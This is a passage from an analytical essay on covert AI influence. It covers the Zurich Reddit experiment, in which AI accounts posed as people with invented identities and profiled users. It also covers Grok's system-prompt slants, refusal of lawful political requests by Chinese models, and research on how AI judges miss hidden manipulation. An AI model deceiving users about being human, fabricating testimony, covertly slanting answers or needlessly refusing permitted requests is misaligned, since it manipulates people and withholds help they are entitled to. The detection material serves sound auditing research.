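Ads can also be useful to the person who sees them. A small carmaker whose name hardly appears in the training data may have no other way to reach the family. An open advertisement for its car would give them an option that an unsponsored answer missed.

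ChatGPT's version of the bargain also meets the standard of consent reasonably well. Users can see the ads, find out why they are getting a particular one, and turn ads off. People on the Free plan who turn them off get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation, but they can still use the service, which is more than most websites offer to people who don't want advertising.

None of this does much to justify hiding advertising in the answer. Hidden advertising might well bring in more money, which could pay for more free messages, but the newspaper bargain works because readers know which parts of the page are advertising. A company that thinks users would accept sponsored answers in return for more free messages could offer them as a separate, plainly described plan and see how many people sign up.

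## The Reddit experiment: AI persuaders posing as people

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used AI accounts that posed as people to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who shifts their view. The team wanted to find out how often an AI could earn one. It didn't tell the members or the moderators, although the forum bans undisclosed AI. Unlike the people who saw ads in a chatbot's answers, the members didn't know they were talking to an AI.

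The researchers have stayed anonymous, but the university confirmed the study to the *Washington Post* (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The moderators published a list of the accounts.

### How the accounts worked

The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. Language models wrote the generic replies from the post alone. For personalised replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a regular member.

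The software assigned each post to one of these at random and generated 16 candidate replies. Another model then chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

The researchers told their profiling model that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy and that users had "provided informed consent", although the users had given no such consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

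Many accounts used invented life stories. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one posed as a male survivor of statutory rape who was 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints that comment and one from an account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage* describes other personas, including a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter and a trauma counsellor. One account, posing as a person, argued with someone who thought AI should never interact with humans on social media.

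The researchers told members they had instructed the models to avoid "deception and lying about true events". Either the instruction failed or the researchers didn't count a made-up biography as deception. When moderators complained about particular comments, the team said it found nothing deceptive in them apart from "the potential ethical issue of impersonation itself".

### How persuasive they were

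In the draft, 18% of personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of generic ones and 9% of those written in the forum's style. About 3% of human comments earned one.

These rates leave out 583 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts answered, because those posts had since disappeared. If people tend to delete a post when the discussion doesn't impress them, the rates are too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is still well above the human figure, though the two may not be strictly comparable. A delta also shows only that someone said they had changed their mind, in a forum where people admire doing so, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

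The accounts could make up whatever experience suited the discussion, which gave them an advantage over honest humans that had nothing to do with skill in argument. The team didn't assign the personas at random, so we can't tell from the results how many deltas were due to them.

The gap between 18.0% with personalisation and 16.8% without it could easily be chance in a sample of this size, so the experiment gives no real evidence that the profiling helped.

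According to the draft, no member ever suggested that an AI had written the comments. But the team told the forum that within two weeks, 21 of its original 34 accounts had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The remaining 13 accounts together posted 10 to 15 comments a day.

### Invented experience was routine

After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to mark claims to an identity, appeals to authority and certain errors of reasoning in each comment. They checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic mistakes.

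| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Appealed to the writer's own experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 3.9% |

Nearly two-thirds of the comments relied partly on something invented, because the models had no experience of their own. The models rarely pretended to hold a qualification. The printed examples of references to the other person's identity include passing mentions of teenagers and Europeans, so the figure for such references is less alarming than it sounds.

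Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts wrote quite differently from people. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments did not claim authority, and that people agreed and disagreed about equally often. The AI accounts disagreed in 93.3% of comments. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human comments came from other discussions, and the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the original post. At least 20 of the 33 accounts must also have been shadow-banned, so other members probably never saw some of these comments.

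The archive shows that the personas weren't just a few bad comments the reviewer missed, but it doesn't record each comment's condition, so we can't tell whether they came mainly from the personalised replies. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that requiring AI accounts to identify themselves won't be enough, and that auditors should also examine how such systems make themselves credible.

### Could research ethics allow this?

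Ethics codes generally allow researchers to deceive the people they study if the risk is low, no honest method would answer the question, and the researchers explain the deception afterwards. The American Psychological Association's code, for example, rules out deception about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress and requires researchers to explain the deception by the time they finish collecting data. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified when research has high social value, but that informed consent remains a cornerstone because it respects people and their autonomy.

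The university told the moderators that the risks were "minimal", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers had some reasonable points. They posted a few comments a day in a forum that gets about 7,000 daily, read them before posting, and chose a place where people ask for counter-arguments. Members had therefore agreed to let others try to change their minds, unlike the family on the car site.

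But the forum's members had agreed to hear from other people. Someone who writes about being abused may tell a fellow survivor things he would never tell a program, and may feel humiliated when he learns that the survivor was a program. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said the research was not low-risk and had caused harm. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, said he felt violated. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. These harms came largely from members finding out, but that is a poor defence of the experiment, because it would favour researchers who never disclose what they did.

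Researchers can run a field experiment without consent at much lower risk. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used accounts that looked either human or openly automated to give small symbolic awards to about 2,200 Reddit users. The researchers avoided forums about politics, mental health and self-help, then screened out individual posts on sensitive topics. The Zurich draft mentions no such exclusion.

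The researchers have a stronger case that there was no other way to learn this. They said that people who know they are in an experiment behave differently from people who don't expect anyone to persuade them, and that real manipulators give no warning. This is plausible, since a general warning roughly halved a political chatbot's influence in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. That test was harmless, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. Later studies came closer to measuring this, with people's consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, volunteers agreed to take part without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. Velez and colleagues told people only that they were in a study and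 might encounter persuasive information, then had a chatbot argue covertly for eight weeks. Neither study reproduces an ordinary argument between strangers on Reddit, so the Reddit researchers were probably right that they would lose some realism by asking for consent.

The researchers could still have asked the moderators, who help with other research projects. The moderators say they would have refused. A refusal would have been inconvenient, but its likelihood didn't make it impossible to ask.

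The argument from necessity also leaves out much of what the team did. To learn whether members could be persuaded by an AI they took for a person, the researchers had to hide the AI, but they didn't have to invent a rape. More than half the comments claimed no identity, so the system could plainly work without one. And because the team never compared comments with and without personas, the personas, which were the most offensive part of the deception, didn't help answer any research question.

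The forum's users learned of the experiment only on 26 April 2025, when the moderators told them. The researchers had contacted the moderators on 17 March, as planned, and more than a month of discussion followed. Someone who awarded a delta in November could have waited five months to learn that the story that persuaded them was false. People who only read the exchange may never find out. By contrast, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which participants were warned beforehand that information might be inaccurate. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy went through a structured correction before leaving.

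So the experiment arguably failed all three conditions, most clearly the second, because of the personas. But the research question was good, and the moderators went too far in saying that the study "demonstrates nothing new". Few experiments have measured AI persuasion among people who hadn't signed up for a study. MacGregor himself thought the researchers meant well and were right to worry about AI.

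### What the ethics committee did

The researchers said that the university's ethics committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. Moderators also complained that the team moved to personalised arguments without a further ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*.

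The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before a study begins. It initially declined to block publication, but the researchers decided not to publish. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that they have since apologised. Reddit banned the accounts, said it would make formal legal demands, and stepped up its efforts to verify that users are human.

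### What a label would have changed

The team mainly hid from members that they were talking to an AI. Members knew that whoever replied was trying to change their mind, so the immediate aim was open, unlike that of the assistant that promoted the Birch. But the team also hid its research purpose, the profiling, and the fact that the biographies were false.

A notice saying "this is an AI" would have kept members from believing an account that claimed to be a Black man or a survivor of abuse. It would also have let them decide whether to reply. The moderators, who called the forum "a decidedly human space", complained mainly that members were denied this choice, and that complaint would stand even if the accounts had persuaded nobody. In the experiment by Oda and colleagues, users were less likely to reply to an account that announced it was a bot.

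A label might have made the comments less persuasive. Such labels had little effect in the studies described earlier, but those studies are a poor guide to Reddit. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to a chatbot even without a label, so they learned almost nothing from the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, people did learn something about the author, but the messages argued about policy. A policy argument is just as good if a machine wrote it, whereas a story about surviving abuse is worthless as testimony if nobody lived through it. A label would therefore probably have weakened the comments that relied on experience and had less effect on those that relied on studies and laws, though nobody has tested this.

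A label identifying the account as an AI wouldn't have revealed that it had read a member's last 100 posts and comments to guess their ethnicity and politics. Laws that require an AI to identify itself, discussed later, would leave that gap unless they also covered personal data. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showing people the chatbot's aim and instructions as well as the label cut the chatbot's effect from about 13 points to 6.3. Members of r/changemyview would already have expected the aim, but the instructions might have surprised them. A notice that covered the instructions would have revealed that university researchers ran the account, that it had guessed personal details from the member's history, and that another AI had picked this reply from 16 as the one most likely to change their mind.

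## Owners and governments that set a model's slant

The Reddit researchers had to secretly bring their AI accounts into a forum where they weren't welcome. On X, formerly Twitter, the company that runs the platform supplies the AI itself. Users can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies in public. They can also press "Explain this post" to get background. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) describes how users can have such assistants explain posts and check claims without leaving the thread.

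Musk controls X and xAI, so he can influence both what people post on X and how an AI explains those posts to them. In China, the government has similar power over every public chatbot because the law restricts what chatbots may say about politics.

### Small edits that could add up

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether models change the politics of a text when asked only to polish it. The team, led by the Oxford Internet Institute with Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute, gave nine models human-written arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics. It told the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the tweets while keeping the user's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

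The team scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using software that classified about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments correctly. The team left out rewrites that had switched sides, since few users would post those, but the remaining rewrites still shifted in stance. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the causes that the rewrites shifted towards, and atheism and the death penalty among those they shifted away from.

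Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because they had learned from much the same web pages. So this slant probably isn't any one company's plan. But a company could easily choose a different slant. When the researchers added a conservative viewpoint to the instructions, the models' lean in favour of abortion weakened, and with more conservative viewpoints it reversed.

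Each of these edits is small, so the team simulated what would happen if many people used the same AI. Everyone in the simulation starts with an opinion between 0 and 1, then repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = *s* × starting opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in the posts they see

Here *s* is how stubborn the person is. Without AI, posts show what their writers think. When AI edits the posts, readers adjust their opinions to the edited versions, and the AI then edits what those readers write.

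The simplest case assumes that everyone uses the AI and is equally stubborn, that connected people influence each other equally, and that each edit moves a post a fixed fraction *p* of the way towards the AI's own position. The average opinion eventually shifts by this many times the bias from a single round of editing:

(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*)

Suppose the AI moves each post a fifth of the way toward the position it favours. If people give 10% of the weight to their starting opinion, the final shift is about 3.2 times the original bias. If they give it 50%, the final shift is about 0.8 times the original bias, so the network dampens the bias slightly.

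The team also ran the simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits based on ones made by one of Google's Gemma models. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the original bias. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

These simulations show how a small bias could grow, but they didn't measure real people's opinions. They also assume that users accept the AI's edits every time, and they leave out news events and traditional media. The figure of 8.9 is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen on a real platform, though it is a reason to study real platforms.

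### The instruction that tilted Grok's explanations

Tsirtsis and colleagues could test X's own instructions for the "Explain this post" button because X had published the template behind it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They inserted a post's address into the template and sent the result to a Grok model through xAI's developer interface, with web search and X search switched on.

They did this for 78 old tweets about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. The team made each request five times, and Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. The team used another AI model, GPT-5.4, to classify which side each claim supported. For pro-choice tweets, 35% of the claims supported the tweet and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life tweets, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. Using a statistical model, the team estimated the gap in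 support at 24 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 9 to 38.

The template contains four guidelines for a good answer. The researchers removed them one at a time and reran the test. The guideline on directly relevant context made Grok's claims more neutral, while the one on scientific studies made them less so. Only one guideline tilted the claims towards one side: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.) This guideline added about 20 points to the gap in support, and the gap that remained without it could have been due to chance.

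The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have had it in mind. A user who read the whole template wouldn't learn that Grok backs pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers could find this out only by running the instructions many times with and without the guideline.

The test covered one topic, and the tweets dated from 2016. It also used a reconstruction of the button, so its results would be misleading if X's actual instructions differed from the published ones. Events in 2025 give some reason to worry about that.

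### Grok's changing instructions in 2025

In February 2025, some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, then asked to see its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

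On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (statement reprinted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). According to Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock.

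Over the 4 July weekend, xAI itself changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok wrote antisemitic posts, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the directive that day.

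Musk first said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. xAI then apologised and said instead that an update had reactivated old code for 16 hours, according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. That code included an instruction to follow the tone and context of the user's post, which xAI said led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

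xAI blamed another line, which told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. So xAI seems to have been running at least one instruction that the public couldn't see, less than two months after promising openness. This may have been carelessness, since Willison says xAI updated the published prompts by hand.

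The next version, Grok 4, often looked up Musk's views before answering. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with a question about colonising Mars. xAI said that when someone asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to match them. The company changed the prompt to discourage this. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok was following its owner's opinions although nobody had told it to.

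The company says all of these were mistakes. But Musk also asked for some changes openly. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates.

The *New York Times* measured the overall effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The prompts therefore let Musk change Grok's politics quickly but not precisely.

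xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the slant in the public version came largely from the prompt and not from training.

Musk's argument for intervening is that the web contains far more left-wing than right-wing writing, so a model that learns from it will lean left unless somebody corrects it. The rewriting experiment partly supports him, since models from several companies favoured gun control and feminism without anyone asking them to. Newspaper owners also choose their papers' politics, and many readers prefer a paper that matches their own views.

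But newspaper readers usually know which way their paper leans. xAI presented Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", which would encourage users to trust a slanted answer. Musk could have told users that Grok was a conservative alternative to ChatGPT, so they would have known to allow for its slant.

### What Chinese models leave out

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's rules for public chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its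 algorithm with the internet regulator before release. Companies must also screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it, or face penalties under several other laws.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from the US. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the US models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

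The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded, and some of these answers omitted the main point. One model's answer about internet censorship was that the government manages the internet lawfully to keep it clean, with no mention of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the US models.

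It's hard to show how much of this the law caused. A model trained on a heavily censored web would know less about some events anyway. But the gap between Chinese and US models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu call this suggestive but not proof that the law was responsible.

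Most of those models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment isolates the politics by changing only the place. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, then swapped the city names and the word for the government. These are the refusal rates in English:

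| Where the activity takes place | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, one of the Chinese models, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to one in China, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The US models refused more often for China too, so Chinese law can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps models have learned that organising a petition in China could get the user into trouble, though the experiment didn't test this.

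Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organise. The Chinese models' refusals partly followed the same pattern. They refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government.

But the models also refused 42% of requests simply to criticise a government, even though most of them could tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly recognised about 95% of the criticism as not mobilising anyone. One possible reason for the refusals is that companies restrict their models more than they need to, because the regulator can punish a company whose model answers too much.

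Chinese models may also avoid a question without refusing to answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers were deflections, such as heavily qualified advice or a suggestion to contact the authorities, compared with 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a related shift in models that interpret images. Users may accept a smooth answer without realising that it leaves something out, which a refusal would at least have made clear.

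Russian models show a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions in Russian about political figures. Some refusals may not have been political, because models sometimes declined when they didn't recognise a name.

### Who can order a change, notice it or contest it

The domination argument depends on how unchecked an owner's or government's power is, and that depends on who can order a change to a model's slant, who can notice it and who can contest it.

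At xAI, Musk could get an answer changed overnight. According to the company, individual employees could also rewrite the instructions of a chatbot that millions of people might see, apparently without anyone else's approval. The review process that xAI promised in May would guard against a rogue employee, but it wouldn't restrain the owner. Xi Jinping's government instead sets broad categories of forbidden content, and companies decide what to refuse in order to comply. A user who is refused help with a petition therefore can't tell whether the state required the refusal or the company added it out of caution.

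X users spotted the changes in February and May within days or even hours, because Grok replies in public, where people could compare its answers, and because the changes were so crude that Grok talked about South Africa under posts about baseball. Nobody could have noticed the abortion slant in the same way, since a user who reads one explanation sees three reasonable claims, and it took more than a thousand to reveal the pattern.

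China's basic rule is less hidden than xAI's instructions were, because the government publishes the law. Anyone who reads it knows that chatbots must restrict political content, but not which answers a company has changed. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a banned topic lose little, since they often ask about it just to test the system. Someone who asks in order to learn is more likely to accept a false or incomplete answer. Publishing the law does little to help that person and doesn't end the government's power over them.

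xAI repeatedly backed down when people objected to Grok's output, but users had no formal way to challenge an instruction and had to rely on embarrassing the company. Governments could do more. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it produced insults about President Erdoğan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The block was a check on xAI, but it was hardly designed to protect users' access to honest answers. On 15 July, a week after Grok's posts praising Hitler, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

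Chinese users are in a weaker position because the regulator that supervises the companies also wants the restrictions. It checks whether models answer sensitive questions in the approved way. A company that gave franker answers to please its customers would risk a fine or closure.

The power argument is therefore stronger against the Chinese government than against Musk, although Grok's instructions were harder to discover than China's law. Journalists, researchers and users put some pressure on xAI. It's much less clear that they could have stopped a less noticeable change.

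### Can users simply switch?

An obvious reply is that nobody has to use Grok, because there are plenty of other chatbots. A company that slants its answers in a way people dislike will lose users to its rivals. Competition may be better than a rule requiring neutrality, because someone would have to decide what counts as neutral, and a government with that job might favour itself.

Rival models offer users some choice. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically prominent people, then judged how positive each description was. Models from different regions of the world differed, and those from the US differed among themselves on progressive values. A user worried about Grok in July 2025 could have asked ChatGPT or Gemini the same question and compared the answers.

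Competition works well against a slant that people have noticed, but they have no reason to switch over one they haven't, as with the Birch instruction. It is also weak against slants that rival models share. Someone who left an AI editor because it favoured gun control would probably find the same slant in its replacement.

Users who want Grok's help with a conversation on X also can't easily take the conversation elsewhere. They could copy a post into ChatGPT, but everyone else in the thread would still see Grok's reply. People who never use AI still read posts by people who do. In the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, 40% of users never let the AI edit their posts, but they still saw posts it had edited for others. To avoid this influence, a person would have to leave the network and the friends and audience they have there.

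Users have much less choice of chatbot in China, which began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Chinese companies compete, and the refusal rates in Pan and Xu's test ranged from 10% to 60%, so switching between them could make a difference. But every company offering a chatbot to the public must follow the same rules, and none can win customers by openly ignoring them.

People outside China can choose other models if they know which one they are using. Many don't know, because companies build products on models made by someone else. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A tourist who got that refusal from a travel app would have little reason to suspect censorship, and might not know that the app ran on DeepSeek.

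## Auditing for hidden aims: why detection is hard

The researchers who found Grok's slant on abortion chose the topic in advance and worked from X's published template. An auditor checking an unfamiliar assistant may not have its instructions or know which topics to test.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav and colleagues tested how well software can spot hidden intentions, their name for covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's answers. The team sorted these into ten categories and built examples of each:

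| Category | What the model does | Topic that set it off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges so that nobody can pin it down | AI |
| Authority bias | Claims expertise it doesn't have | Law |
| Safetyism | Refuses harmless requests as unsafe | Pizza |
| Simulated consensus | Invents agreement ("most people think...") | Intermittent fasting |
| Unsafe coding | Writes insecure code | Python |
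| Commercial manipulation | Works in praise for a product | Cars (always Mercedes) |
| Political manipulation | Favours an ideology while sounding neutral | Immigration |
| Selective personalisation | Flatters users and mirrors their views | Electric cars |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses guilt, fear or false intimacy | Food |
| Disinformation and bias | States false or skewed claims confidently | China |

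Some of these examples are hidden aims only in a loose sense. Anyone can see a refusal to discuss pizza, and a model may write insecure code only because it learned from insecure code.

The team also looked for all ten categories in three publicly available models that nobody had tampered with, giving each model five prompts per category. Every model produced at least one example. The prompts were meant to provoke such answers, so the results don't show how common those answers are. In one printed example of commercial manipulation, a very small DeepSeek model wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which may just be a slip.

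### How much the AI judges missed

To measure detection, the team needed answers it knew were manipulative or clean. It used ChatGPT to write 4,000 questions, 400 for each category. Two small off-the-shelf models answered them under instructions to manipulate only when a question touched the chosen topic. About half the answers were manipulative. Three people checked a tenth of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the team's labels 87.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the category. None of this required retraining a model, so almost any deployer could do the same.

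The team first tried conventional classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Each category had a second topic, so the team could, for instance, train a classifier on needless refusals about pizza and test it on needless refusals about plants. The classifiers did well on the topic they were trained on, but in most categories they failed on the new one because they had learned to recognise the topic more than the manipulation.

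Language models did better as judges. The team tested them under three conditions, giving them a description of the one manipulation to look for, definitions of all ten, or only a general request to look for manipulation. The table gives the share of manipulative answers each judge missed, then the share of clean answers it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | One description | All ten definitions | General request |
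|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% missed, 10% false alarms | 9%, 29% | 20%, 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18%, 11% | 18%, 21% | 27%, 10% |
| o3 | 22%, 10% | 33%, 13% | 52%, 3% |

The general request is closest to a real audit, because auditors don't know what they will find. With that request, o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, missed more than half the manipulation. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the clean answers. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. When the team read the reasoning of another judge, QwQ-32B, they often found that it had reasoned its way to accepting a manipulative answer as harmless.

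Miss rates varied widely by category. With only a general request, GPT-4.1 missed 96% of the strategic vagueness, and o3 missed all of it. This may reflect a disagreement about what counts as manipulation, since many people wouldn't call a heavily hedged answer manipulative. Without that category, GPT-4.1's average miss rate falls from 20% to about 12%.

The results for commercial manipulation are odder, and they matter most for a case like the Birch. They show that telling a judge exactly what to look for doesn't always help. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of the product promotion when given a description of commercial manipulation, but only 14% when given the general request. Perhaps it applied the description too strictly and didn't flag praise for Mercedes that didn't look covert enough, though the team didn't test this.

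### When manipulation is rare, most flags are wrong

Half the answers in the test set were manipulative, and in a real product the share is probably much lower. This share is the prevalence. It strongly affects precision, the share of flagged answers that really are manipulative:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose an auditor collects 100,000 answers, of which 1% are manipulative, and gives them to GPT-4.1 with only a general request. The model misses 20% of the manipulative answers, so it finds 800 of the 1,000. It also wrongly flags 19% of the 99,000 clean answers, or 18,810. Only about 4% of the 19,610 flagged answers are manipulative.

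Nothing about the judge has to change for precision to collapse like this:

| Prevalence | Share of GPT-4.1's flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

If 1% of answers were manipulative, the judge could raise only 800 false alarms among the 99,000 clean answers for half its flags to be right. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, compared with GPT-4.1's 19%. o3 raises far fewer false alarms, so about one in seven or eight of its flags would be right, but it would miss half the manipulation.

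Nobody knows the true prevalence, and Srivastav and colleagues didn't try to measure it. Prevalence also depends on where the auditor looks. The Birch instruction may affect very few chatbot conversations, but it could affect nearly every answer the car site gives to a family choosing between those two cars. An auditor who asks the right question on the right site faces a prevalence closer to 50% than to 1%, and most of the flags will be right, but it is hard to know which question to ask.

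### What an honest answer would look like

An auditor could also count the flags instead of judging each one. If the instruction slanted half the car site's answers, GPT-4.1 would flag about 50% of the site's answers instead of its usual 19%, and a few hundred answers would be enough to reveal the difference. But the auditor would need to know how often GPT-4.1 flags the same assistant's answers without the instruction. The researchers could measure this because they switched the manipulation on and off themselves, but someone testing a finished product from outside usually can't.

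Srivastav and colleagues point out that there is no agreed picture of how a model behaves when it isn't manipulating anyone. The line between helpful persuasion, suitable personalisation and covert manipulation shifts with the user, the subject and the conversation so far. An honest adviser might well tell a family with a pushchair that the Birch is worth a look, so you can't tell from the words alone whether the assistant wrote them for the family's benefit or the site's.

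People also disagree about this. The three people who checked the test set agreed closely on most categories but only moderately on vagueness and unsafe code, even though the manipulation was meant to be obvious.

The test was easier than a real audit because the manipulation was overt, each answer was supposed to contain only one kind, and each conversation was a single question and reply. A real assistant could spread its influence over many turns, so that no single message looked wrong. Srivastav and colleagues therefore expect detectors to do worse in practice.

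That doesn't follow for every kind of audit. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a second kind of manipulation that the team hadn't labelled. The newest judge was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Most importantly, the judges saw one answer at a time, whereas an auditor can collect as many as they like.

### Thirty answers instead of one

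Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, combined weak evidence from many answers. The method uses a base model, one trained only on raw text, which can calculate how probable any piece of writing is. Amram places a short description of an assistant above the answer, for instance that it secretly wants to harm the user, and measures the answer's probability. Then Amram repeats this with a neutral description and compares the two:

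score = log P(answer, given the suspected aim) − log P(answer, given the neutral description)

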